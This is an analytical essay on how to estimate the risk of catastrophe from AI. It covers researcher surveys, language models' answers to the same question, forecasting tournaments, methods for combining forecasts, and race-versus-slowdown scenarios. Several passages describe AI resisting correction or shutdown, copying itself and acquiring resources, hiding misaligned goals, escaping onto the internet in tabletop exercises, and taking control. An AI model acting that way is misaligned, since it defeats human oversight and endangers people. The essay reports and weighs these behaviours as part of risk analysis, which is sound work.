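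The 2024 survey had a lower response rate. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6 percent, but that counts everyone who began the survey, and the responses they analyzed came from about 4 percent of the people invited. They did not pay respondents, and they describe their sample as a convenience sample, so their survey is at least as open to self-selection as the one they criticize.

### Who counts as an expert

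Surveys of different experts give different results. Grace and colleagues describe two earlier surveys. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed authors from two of the same conferences, and their median estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome was only 2 percent. In 2022, Michael and colleagues asked language technology specialists whether decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 36 percent agreed.

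People who work on existential risk give much higher figures. In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in that field, asked participants for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 answers that participants allowed the organizers to publish had a median of 25 percent and a mean of 34 percent, and ranged from 5 to 95 percent.

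| Survey | People who answered | Share of those invited | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 authors from two AI conferences | 20% | Median of 2% for an extremely bad outcome |
| Michael and colleagues, 2022 | 327 specialists in language technology | 5% | 36% think a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war is plausible |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 authors from six leading venues | 15% | Median of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment |
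| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers | 4% | 3% name existential risk as their greatest worry |
| Summit on Existential Security, 2026 | 59 leaders in work on existential risk | Not given | Median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 |

The summit's question covered every cause, so its 25 percent is not an estimate for AI alone. One participant had in mind nuclear war after a collapse of civilization. Participants also disagreed about disempowerment. One put the chance of extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad in itself. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

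Selection is an even bigger problem. Few people spend their careers on existential risk if they think it is tiny, and the organizers chose whom to invite. One critic complained that the summit drew its participants from a single school of thought and asked them to read essays by some of that school's most prominent members. The organizers replied that many participants had probably answered before reading the essays.

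But selection also affects surveys of ordinary AI researchers. Someone who believes that advanced AI will probably kill everyone has a strong reason not to help build it, so the conferences may attract people who worry less. Mitchell also pointed out that Grace and colleagues left out the main conferences on AI ethics, where researchers might worry more about present harms than about extinction.

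In another survey, on why experts disagree, 78 percent of respondents thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence," the argument that an AI with almost any goal would seek resources and resist correction. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with such ideas.

Learning the arguments may make people more worried, which would be a reason to give more weight to those who know them. But people who are already worried are also more likely to read about the subject. A researcher may think the danger is too remote to be worth studying, for reasons unrelated to instrumental convergence.

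*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of an audience that had come to Harvard in March 2026 to hear Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. Of the 15 people who had known little about the subject, nine raised their estimates of the risk after about an hour and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, eight didn't change their estimates and two lowered them. This is a little evidence that hearing the arguments makes newcomers more worried, but these newcomers heard them mainly from a committed advocate, and some may have felt pressure to agree.

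The Harvard audience's median was about 50 percent even before the talk, ten times the median in the survey whose question Kestin and Soares had adapted. Most of that difference presumably comes from who chose to attend. Kestin and Soares had also added an instruction to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded by outside intervention. That assumption is closer to a race than anything in the other surveys, but companies can be unimpeded without racing. To learn how much a race affects researchers' estimates, someone would have to ask a random half of a sample to assume a race and the other half to assume coordinated pacing.

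### Little time and round numbers

The 2023 survey took about 15 minutes and covered many topics besides extinction. Dietterich doubts that most respondents analyzed the risks carefully, and the survey didn't ask them to justify their figures. He would rather see funding for research that assesses each risk in detail.

He is probably right that most people gave a quick guess. Such guesses seem unstable, since an hour's discussion at Harvard raised the estimates of people who knew little about the subject by an average of 12 percentage points. But quick guesses aren't necessarily too high. In the 2023 survey, people who had thought a lot about the social effects of very advanced AI gave figures similar to or somewhat higher than those of people who had not.

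Round numbers are another sign of guessing. A person who says 5 percent might say the same if their considered view were 3 or 7. Some critics also suspect that people who aren't used to probabilities say "5 percent" when they mean "almost impossible." AI Impacts replies that people who think in whole numbers and consider extinction almost impossible would naturally say 0 or 1 percent. It adds that many people gave 10 percent or more, and it would be strange if they too had meant a tiny number. This is convincing for the median, but the lowest answers are harder to interpret, since someone who says 1 percent could mean anything from 1 in 70 to 1 in a million.

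### Knowing AI and predicting it

Being very good at building AI doesn't necessarily make someone good at predicting its effects on the world, which depend on governments, companies and armies as well as on the technology. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that experts in other subjects have often forecast poorly. The researchers' answers also vary so much that they can't all be close to right. If the true probability is 5 percent, everyone who said 50 percent was far off, and vice versa.

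Some of the forecasts in their survey can already be compared with events. As a group, respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem. The survey took place in 2023, so this put the mathematics in 2043 at the earliest, but AI had solved several famous open problems by 2026.

This was a large underestimate of progress in a subject close to their own field. Their estimates of extinction were not necessarily too low, though, because the general question had no deadline, so AI that arrives early need not raise the answer. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which the group expected an even chance of machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years closer, but their median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5 percent and the mean fell from 14 to 9 percent. Someone who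 thinks that an early arrival leaves too little time for safety work should still expect these researchers to be more worried now.

### What the surveys can establish

AI Impacts does not regard the figures as reliable forecasts, but it defends the surveys on other grounds. For example, people used to say that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction, which would be a good reason for the public to relax if it were true. The surveys show it is false, even if selection or wording has inflated the estimates severalfold.

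Another defense is that governments have to guess at AI's dangers anyway when they decide whether to speed it up or regulate it. The guesses of thousands of people who know the technology may be better than the unstated guesses of a few officials. The average of many rough guesses is often more accurate than most of the individual guesses, because errors in different directions cancel out. Averaging doesn't correct a mistake that people share, such as assuming that any serious risk must be at least 1 percent.

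The surveys are therefore strong evidence that concern is widespread among researchers, but much weaker evidence about the size of the risk. Forecasters who had expected researchers to dismiss the danger should raise their own estimates after reading the surveys, while those who already knew that researchers were divided have less reason to change theirs.

### Opinion since 2023

The 2023 figures predate three years of rapid progress, and no follow-up results have been published. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but its website still listed the results as "coming soon" in June 2026.

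Other evidence suggests that concern has grown or become more specific. In August and September 2025, interviewers spoke to 25 leading researchers from universities and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping frontier development.

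In 2023, only 35 percent preferred slower progress, while 39 percent preferred faster progress. The comparison is loose, because Grace and colleagues asked which speed over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. They also told respondents to assume that every project would slow down or speed up equally. That assumption removes the fear of a rival getting ahead, so some of the 35 percent might have opposed a slowdown by one company or country alone.

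Support for a slowdown also doesn't show how likely a researcher thinks catastrophe is. A researcher who puts the probability at 2 percent may support a slowdown because they think that is far too high a risk to take with everyone's lives, while another who puts it at 20 percent may oppose one because they think it would only help a more reckless competitor.

### What language models answer

In November 2026, Kauk put the general question from the 2023 survey to 241 language models from 33 developers. Each model answered five times at every reasoning setting it offered, and had to name the most likely cause of the catastrophe. The median estimate was 10 percent and the mean 10.2 percent. The middle 90 percent of models gave estimates between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a far narrower range than the researchers' 0 to 70 percent.

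The models' agreement on about 10 percent is less impressive than the same agreement would be among 241 people who had studied the question separately. Developers trained the models on much of the same text, which probably included the survey and the published estimates of famous researchers, and used similar methods to shape their answers. Eighteen percent of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk thinks the 10 percent plausibly reflects an average of what people have written.

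A formula shows how much agreement of this kind is worth. Suppose *n* estimates are equally reliable, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *ρ*, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average of the estimates is then only as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

If the errors of 241 models have a correlation of 0.5, their answers are worth about two independent estimates. Even with a correlation of 0.1, they are worth just under ten. The narrow range of answers doesn't show what the correlation is, because a mistake shared by all the models would move every answer in the same direction without widening the range. Combining the models' 10 percent with the surveys would also count some of the researchers' opinions twice.

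Some differences between models are harder to explain by repetition alone. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, with the typical figure rising from 7 percent among the cheapest to 13 percent among the most expensive. The higher estimates may reflect better information about what AI can do, but they may also reflect greater recall of what worried experts have written. Letting a model reason for longer hardly changed its estimate but widened its range of possible values, mostly upward.

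Loss of control was the main cause in 88 percent of the models' answers, and competition in 10 percent. Each answer could give only one main cause, so a race that led someone to deploy an AI nobody could control might have counted as either. The 10 percent figure therefore doesn't show that the models rate racing as unimportant.

To test whether the models are doing more than repeating people, Kauk suggests withholding published estimates of the risk from a model's training and then asking it the same question. An answer still close to 10 percent would be some evidence of the model's own judgment, though the model would still have learned about AI from what people wrote.

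## Using forecasters and their track record

Few of the researchers who answer surveys have a forecasting record that anyone has checked, but superforecasters do. Over a year or two, they gave accurate probabilities for short-term questions, usually outside their own field, such as who would win a foreign election or what the price of gold would be. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve forecasts, asked superforecasters and experts how likely humanity was to die out, and offered them money for persuading one another.

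### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. FRI's research director explains the four stages in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024):

1. Each person made forecasts privately, before seeing anyone else's.
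2. Superforecasters discussed the questions in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. They could then revise their forecasts.
3. The organizers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other.
4. Each team read the other teams' forecasts and could revise again.

Participants explained their reasoning in writing throughout. The organizers set money aside to reward accurate short-term forecasts in 2024 and 2030, and gave cash prizes to people whose teammates found their explanations most useful.

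A prize paid in 2100 would do little to motivate forecasters now, so FRI used reciprocal scoring for long-term questions. Participants gave their own forecasts, then predicted the superforecasters' and experts' forecasts, and earned more for closer predictions. The hope is that thinking carefully about the question is the best way to predict what other careful people will conclude. In an earlier FRI experiment with 1,500 members of the public, people paid to predict superforecasters' answers were about as accurate as people paid for being right, and both groups were more accurate than people with no such reward. But that experiment used short-term questions, and reciprocal scoring also rewards people for correctly predicting a mistake that everyone else is making.

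### What the forecasters concluded

"Catastrophe" in the tournament meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant a world population below 5,000. Hadshar, who summarized the AI results with FRI, gives these medians:

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
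| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Neither event covers a future in which AI takes power permanently but leaves most people alive. The questions weren't conditional on a race, or even on anyone building AGI. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the AI experts' from 2 to 6 percent. Part of the rise may come from the wording, because the later question wasn't explicitly limited to extinction caused by AI.

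Only about 30 of the participants were AI experts, and they were volunteers. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that 42 percent of all the experts, but 9 percent of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes existential risk very seriously. The superforecasters may also have been more worried than their peers. Karger recalls that three of those he invited declined because they thought the risks weren't real.

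Experts didn't give higher numbers for every risk. Both groups put the chance of extinction from asteroids and other natural causes, for which there are millions of years of data, at about 0.004 percent.

The participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates. The top fifth of the AI experts had a median of 0.24 percent for extinction by 2100, compared with 3 percent for AI experts as a whole. This is a weak reason to prefer the lower figure, because that top fifth was five people. Superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known.

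### Four months of argument

Between the first stage and the last, the AI experts' median forecast for extinction by 2100 fell from 6 to 3 percent, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5 to 0.38 percent. The gap shrank by about half in percentage points, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Persuasion may not explain the convergence, since about half of the experts dropped out along the way.

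In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the organizers concluded that neither side had materially changed the other's views. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to embarrass them. As evidence, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts only about the distant future and overestimated how worried other people were. But someone who thinks the danger will come from AI that doesn't exist yet would also make extreme forecasts only for later dates.

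The discussions may also have been too shallow to change anyone's mind. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* includes an account by Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part. He complained that the organizers had spread the debate over 59 questions, and said he had noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Karger, who read the exchanges as they happened, thought some were excellent and others were like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand."

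### Skeptics and worried experts

The Forecasting Research Institute then ran a smaller project on AI risk alone. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes its 22 participants, who were chosen because they disagreed. According to Karger, the worried group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25 percent and the skeptics put it at 0.1 percent. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the project. By the end they largely understood one another's arguments but had barely changed their estimates.

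The organizers also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two groups closer, and asked participants how they would revise their estimates if each event happened. Learning whether the most useful of these events had happened would, on average, narrow the 25-point gap by only about one point.

One such question was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would conclude that the best AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The skeptics agreed that this would be alarming and said it would raise their estimate from 0.1 to 1 percent, but they gave it only a 1 percent chance of happening. The expected rise was therefore less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

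It now looks less remote, because METR's 2026 pilot found that AI agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment. If METR does reach the stronger conclusion, the skeptics should, by their own account, raise their estimates tenfold, to only 1 percent.

The two groups agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. Both thought AI would probably outperform people in at least 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100. The skeptics put the chance at 90 percent and the worried group at 88 percent. They were also fairly close on the chance of a broader set of disasters over the next thousand years, which included extinction and the loss of half the world's population. The skeptics put that chance at 30 percent and the worried group at 40 percent.

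If the risk were the same every year, a 30 percent risk over a thousand years would mean nearly 3 percent by 2100. The skeptics' estimate of 0.1 percent is far lower, so they must expect either that most of the danger will come after 2100 or that most of the disasters will be less severe than the one they were judging for this century. Their estimates depend largely on how soon they think AI will become dangerous.

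### How the short-term forecasts turned out

FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* analyzes the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Four were about how well AI would do on particular tests, and the table shows the probability each group gave the actual results.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
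| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both the experts and the superforecasters expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters did worse. The four results all depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Each result was between two and four times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, but that would be the combined ratio only if the results were independent.

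In climate technology, the experts were less accurate than the superforecasters, this time because the experts expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Experts had expected faster change than superforecasters in both fields, but were more accurate only in the field that changed quickly. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

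Neither group's typical member beat two very simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. More importantly for estimates of catastrophe, accuracy on these short-term questions had almost no correlation with how worried forecasters were about long-term risk.

### Forecasts since 2025

FRI has since set up a continuing panel called LEAP, on which experts, superforecasters and members of the public forecast AI progress. The writer Benjamin Todd joined it in August 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts, including some from the panel, with what happened by October 2026:

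| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd's 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average of all three groups | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd's 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most expected 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
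| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most expected 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters expected $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

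Forecasters have also overestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario from Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, described extremely rapid progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75 percent. Todd also notes that most forecasters rightly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

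Todd attributes his forecasts of too little AI progress to two mistakes. He gave too much weight to the chance that progress, which had sped up in 2024, would slow down again. He also hadn't fully appreciated that on many tests a rise from 2 to 4 percent takes about as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20 percent, so low scores can climb suddenly.

Forecasters who know about these errors still make them. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematical puzzles, before the end of the year. Todd notes that OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of them in September. Specialized AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but they have also underestimated AI.

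### Whether slow forecasts mean low estimates of risk

Forecasters who expected AI to stay weak had reason to think it harmless. McCluskey says that many superforecasters in the tournament suspected recent progress was hype, and their teams' written arguments included doubts that larger models would keep getting better. Those doubts now look wrong. The superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 2060, and the experts' was 2046. If it comes much sooner, there will be less time to make it safe and more years before 2100 in which it could do harm. On this view, the superforecasters' 0.38 percent is too low, and perhaps the experts' 3 percent is too.

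However, both groups already expected advanced AI well before 2100, so the superforecasters' low estimates depended heavily on what they thought would happen afterward. Some expected regulation to work, or AI to help with its own safety. Others thought it would be extremely hard to kill everyone, including millions of people in remote places. A wrong forecast about a mathematics test is weak evidence that they were wrong on these questions, and the forecasters who underestimated AI's progress on the tests were right about employment.

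The answers that assumed AGI by 2070 show roughly how much the mistake matters. With that assumption, the superforecasters' median rose about fourfold, to 1 percent, which was still a sixth of the experts'. A reader who had relied on the 0.38 percent now has good reason to use something nearer 1 percent, or higher if AGI arrives decades before 2070, a case FRI didn't ask about. The record of slow forecasts doesn't justify 10 or 50 percent without a further argument about alignment or human institutions.

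Forecasters have also responded differently to the same news. Between the summers of 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, the estimated probability of an AI-caused catastrophe on the forecasting website Metaculus rose from 6 to 15 percent. When FRI asked a few tournament participants again in May 2023, most kept their earlier estimates.

### Why nobody can score an extinction forecast

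A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes an ordinary event has a 3 percent chance will get the best score on average by saying 3 percent.

Scoring forecasts doesn't work for extinction, because nobody will be around to work out the score if it happens. Forecasts can be scored only if extinction doesn't happen, so a forecast of 0 percent always gets the best score, whatever the forecaster believes.

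Waiting until 2100 wouldn't settle the argument either. If humanity survives, the superforecasters will have given that outcome a 99.6 percent chance and the AI experts 97 percent. Someone who initially trusted the two groups equally should then favor the superforecasters by only 50.7 percent to 49.3. For more ordinary events, one could collect hundreds of 3 percent forecasts and check whether about 3 percent came true, but extinction can't happen repeatedly. Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on accuracy comes slowly in this field and that good short-term substitutes are hard to find.

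Prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, have the same problem. A contract that pays out on extinction is worthless because nobody would be alive to collect. One that pays a dollar if humanity survives is worth nearly a dollar, less interest, even to traders who think extinction is likely, because they would have no use for the money if humanity died out. Market prices would therefore imply a risk close to zero whether traders put it at 1 percent or 50 percent.

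In theory, a pessimist can bet on catastrophe by borrowing money now and repaying it with extra interest if the world survives, which avoids having to collect winnings after a catastrophe. But a 3 percent risk by 2100 would add only about 0.04 percentage points a year to a fair interest rate, far less than the usual uncertainty about whether a borrower will repay.

A market could pay out on a warning sign, such as METR's stronger conclusion, or on a disaster with many survivors. Traders could then profit from being right, but someone would still have to judge how much either event should raise the estimated probability of extinction. The skeptics and the worried group disagreed about that kind of judgment.

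### Combining forecasts that disagree

Suppose one forecaster gives catastrophe a probability of 1 percent and another gives it 50 percent. The ordinary, or arithmetic, average is 25.5 percent. The geometric average is the square root of the product:

√(0.01 × 0.50) = 0.071, or about 7 percent

Geometric averages of probabilities can be inconsistent. If two forecasters put the probability of catastrophe at 1 and 50 percent, the geometric average is about 7 percent. The geometric average of their probabilities of avoiding catastrophe, 99 and 50 percent, is about 70 percent, and the two averages don't add up to 100. People who favor geometric averaging usually average the odds instead. Odds of 1 to 99 and 1 to 1 have a geometric average of about 1 to 10, which is a probability of about 9 percent.

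The arithmetic average is right for someone who thinks that one of the two forecasters has the correct picture of the world, and that each is equally likely to be the one who does. In 200 hypothetical futures, 100 for each picture, catastrophe happens in 1 of the first 100 and 50 of the second 100. That is 51 out of 200, or 25.5 percent.

Geometric averaging is easier to justify when the forecasters share a picture of the world but each misjudges the odds somewhat, and is as likely to put them ten times too high as ten times too low. It is also convenient because if new evidence doubles both forecasters' odds, the combined odds double too. With an arithmetic average, that happens only if the weight given to each forecaster also changes.

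The weakness of the average based on odds is that tiny probabilities have a huge effect on it. If the optimist said 0.01 percent instead of 1 percent, this average would fall from 9 to 1 percent, while the arithmetic average would hardly change. Few people can reliably tell 0.01 percent from 1 percent, and their answers can depend heavily on the format of the question.

Forecasters at 1 and 50 percent probably see the world differently, as the skeptics and the worried group did, so the arithmetic average suits them better. But the result then depends heavily on the weights. Giving the pessimist a 10 percent chance of being right, instead of 50 percent, lowers the average from 25.5 to 5.9 percent. The blogger Scott Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at 33 percent before reading the tournament's results, then lowered his estimate to between 20 and 25 percent. That is roughly what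 he would get by giving the AI experts' 3 percent a third of the weight.

For a large group, the median is a good default. FRI found that the median forecast was more accurate than the typical participant's by about one standard deviation. The median works less well when a group consists of two camps. Eighty-eight superforecasters and 29 AI experts answered FRI's question about extinction, so a median of all 117 would mainly reflect whom FRI recruited.

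Karger warns against assuming that the true probability lies between the two groups' forecasts, since both could be too high or both too low. He suggests trying each group's figure to see whether the decision changes. When the economist Matt Clancy studied whether faster scientific progress was worth its dangers, many of his results depended on whose forecasts he used.

Suppose a government would delay a new AI system if the risk were above 15 percent, and two forecasters put the risk at 1 and 50 percent. The arithmetic average is 25.5 percent and the geometric average is about 7 percent, so the decision depends on which average the adviser uses. In that case, the adviser should report both forecasts and explain what the forecasters disagree about. If the government would delay at any risk above 0.5 percent, both forecasts support a delay and the adviser doesn't need to combine them.

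## Comparing a race with a slower path

A government deciding whether to slow AI down needs to know how much a delay would reduce the risk, as well as how large the risk is. If catastrophe is 50 percent likely with a race and 49 percent likely without one, slowing down achieves very little. If catastrophe is only 10 percent likely without a race, slowing down may be the most important thing the government could do.

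### How much of the risk is due to racing

The calculation needs at least two clearly defined paths. Suppose that on one, developers race to superintelligence, and on the other, an international agreement delays it by ten years. Someone thinks the race is 70 percent likely, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 40 percent with the race and 15 percent with the agreement. The total risk is

0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 32.5 percent

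If the agreement were certain, the risk would be 15 percent. The possibility of a race adds 17.5 percentage points, which is the 25-point difference between the paths multiplied by the 70 percent chance of a race. The table shows how the risk changes when one input rises by 20 points and the others stay the same.

| Change | Total risk | Due to racing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 17.5 points |
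| Chance of a race rises to 90% | 37.5% | 22.5 points |
| Risk with a race rises to 60% | 46.5% | 31.5 points |
| Risk on the slower path rises to 35% | 38.5% | 3.5 points |

In the last row, the total goes up, but the part due to racing almost disappears. Someone who becomes more pessimistic about AI in general may therefore have less reason to oppose the race. If the slower path were riskier than the race, as some advocates of racing believe, the part due to racing would be negative.

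Few policies could guarantee an agreement. A policy that lowered the chance of a race from 70 to 60 percent would reduce the total risk by 2.5 percentage points, a tenth of the 25-point difference in risk between a race and an agreement.

The deadline has to be late enough for both paths to reach superintelligence. With a deadline of 2035, almost any ten-year delay would look safe because superintelligence would not exist yet.

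Two paths may be too few, since the slower path could mean a delay of three months or ten years. In October 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt distinguished four plans, A to D, by how much political will there is to reduce the risk and how much lead time developers have. The same method works with more than two paths, as long as their probabilities add up to 100 percent.

A harder problem is that the difference between two conditional probabilities may not be the effect of racing. More people die in hospitals than in hotels because sick people go to hospitals. Similarly, governments may slow AI down mainly when it looks dangerous, which would make the slower path look worse than it is.

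In a hypothetical set of 100 equally likely futures, alignment is hard in 50 and easy in 50. Governments slow down in 25 of the hard futures but only 5 of the easy ones. When alignment is hard, the risk of catastrophe is 80 percent with a race and 40 percent without. When it is easy, the risk is 20 percent with a race and zero without. Catastrophe then happens in 29 of the 70 futures with a race (41 percent) and 10 of the 30 without (33 percent). This 8-point gap understates the effect of racing because governments slow down more often when alignment is hard. Slowing down in the 70 futures with a race would have prevented 19 of the 29 catastrophes and lowered their risk by 27 points.

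A survey that asks people to compare the risk with and without a treaty should therefore tell them to assume that governments sign the treaty for reasons unrelated to how dangerous AI looks.

### The AI Futures Project's scenarios

*AI 2027*, a scenario from Daniel Kokotajlo's group, has two endings. In the race ending, the leading American company keeps going despite signs that its AI is misaligned, and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the slowdown ending, the company pauses long enough to build AI that obeys, but a small group of people ends up with enormous power. The scenario describes how each ending could happen but doesn't give a probability for either.

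The group published a recommendation in July 2026, when Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its call to delay superintelligence until 2040. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted. Kokotajlo explained the options in an interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*:

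- **Plan D:** Companies race as fast as they can and let AI improve itself.
- **Plan C:** The United States still races China, but gives up a few months of its lead for safety.
- **Plan B:** The United States does the same and also tries to hold China back, perhaps by sabotage.
- **Plan S:** Governments shut down AI development.
- **Plan A:** The United States and China agree to slow down, publish their AI research and inspect each other's data centers. They stop for several years at AI about as good as the best human experts, and use it to work on alignment.

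The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15 percent. He described loss of control in the current race as "more likely than not," without giving a number.

Another of his figures makes it possible to be more exact. In July 2026 he told the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* that there was a 70 percent chance of AI going horribly wrong. Many people took this to mean extinction, but according to Hamamoto, who analyzed the interview on a company blog, he meant a very large catastrophe in which AI takes control. If that is his overall estimate, and if the 15 percent refers to the same kind of event, the risk without Plan A must be between

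(0.70 − 0.05 × 0.15) ÷ 0.95 = 73 percent

and

(0.70 − 0.20 × 0.15) ÷ 0.80 = 84 percent

Making Plan A certain would then reduce the overall risk by 55 percentage points. This is a rough reconstruction, and the 73 to 84 percent is an average over several very different plans, including a shutdown.

The gap is wide because Kokotajlo thinks alignment needs a lot of time. A misaligned AI might hide its goals, so developers can't rely on testing and fixing the problems they find. They may have to stop several times and retrain a system from the beginning. He thinks three months is nowhere near enough, and that even ten years would probably be too short for human researchers alone. He finds it plausible that they could succeed in a few years with help from vast numbers of trustworthy, human-level AIs.

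If he is right, the few months in Plan C would help little. Someone who expects alignment to take a few months could estimate almost as low a risk for Plan C as for Plan A, and would see much less reason to negotiate with China.

His group has also run about 100 tabletop exercises, in which people play the governments, the companies and the AI. Takeovers were common, but the person playing the AI decided whether it was misaligned, so the number of takeovers isn't evidence of how likely misalignment is. The games are more useful for finding ways a plan could fail. Three or four ended similarly. An AI escaped and governments agreed to shut down most data centers, but the United States, China or both kept a small secret project going with smuggled chips, and the escaped AI was still hiding on the internet.

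### How a slower path could go wrong

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls the collapse of the agreement the biggest risk of going too slowly. Russia and the United States limited their nuclear weapons for decades, but the last treaty broke down over Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

A country could also cheat. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5 percent of existing AI chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Meanwhile, better chips and algorithms would make inspection steadily harder. These are reasons to finish the safety work within a decade or two.

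If an agreement collapsed, the race that followed could be faster than the one it stopped. Kokotajlo thinks developers might by then have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. Plan A therefore gives the United States and China each a way to destroy the other's new data centers. The Americans might build theirs in Mongolia and the Chinese theirs in Canada, so that destroying them would be less likely to start a war.

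Tom Davidson suggests banning new data centers instead, while allowing better algorithms. If the deal failed, developers would still need time to build data centers. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative, but worries that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. He also thinks safer kinds of AI may need more computing power.

The possibility of collapse belongs in the estimate for the slower path. In the earlier example, suppose the 15 percent applies only if the agreement lasts, and that a collapse leads to a faster race with a 50 percent risk. If the chance of collapse is 30 percent, the risk after signing is

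0.7 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 25.5 percent

That is still well below the 40 percent risk of racing now. Signing would be riskier only if the chance of collapse were above 71 percent.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. For instance, an exemption for national security could move AI work into military programs with less oversight. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it would help. The system for enforcing a pause could make governments more authoritarian, and a temporary ban could become permanent.

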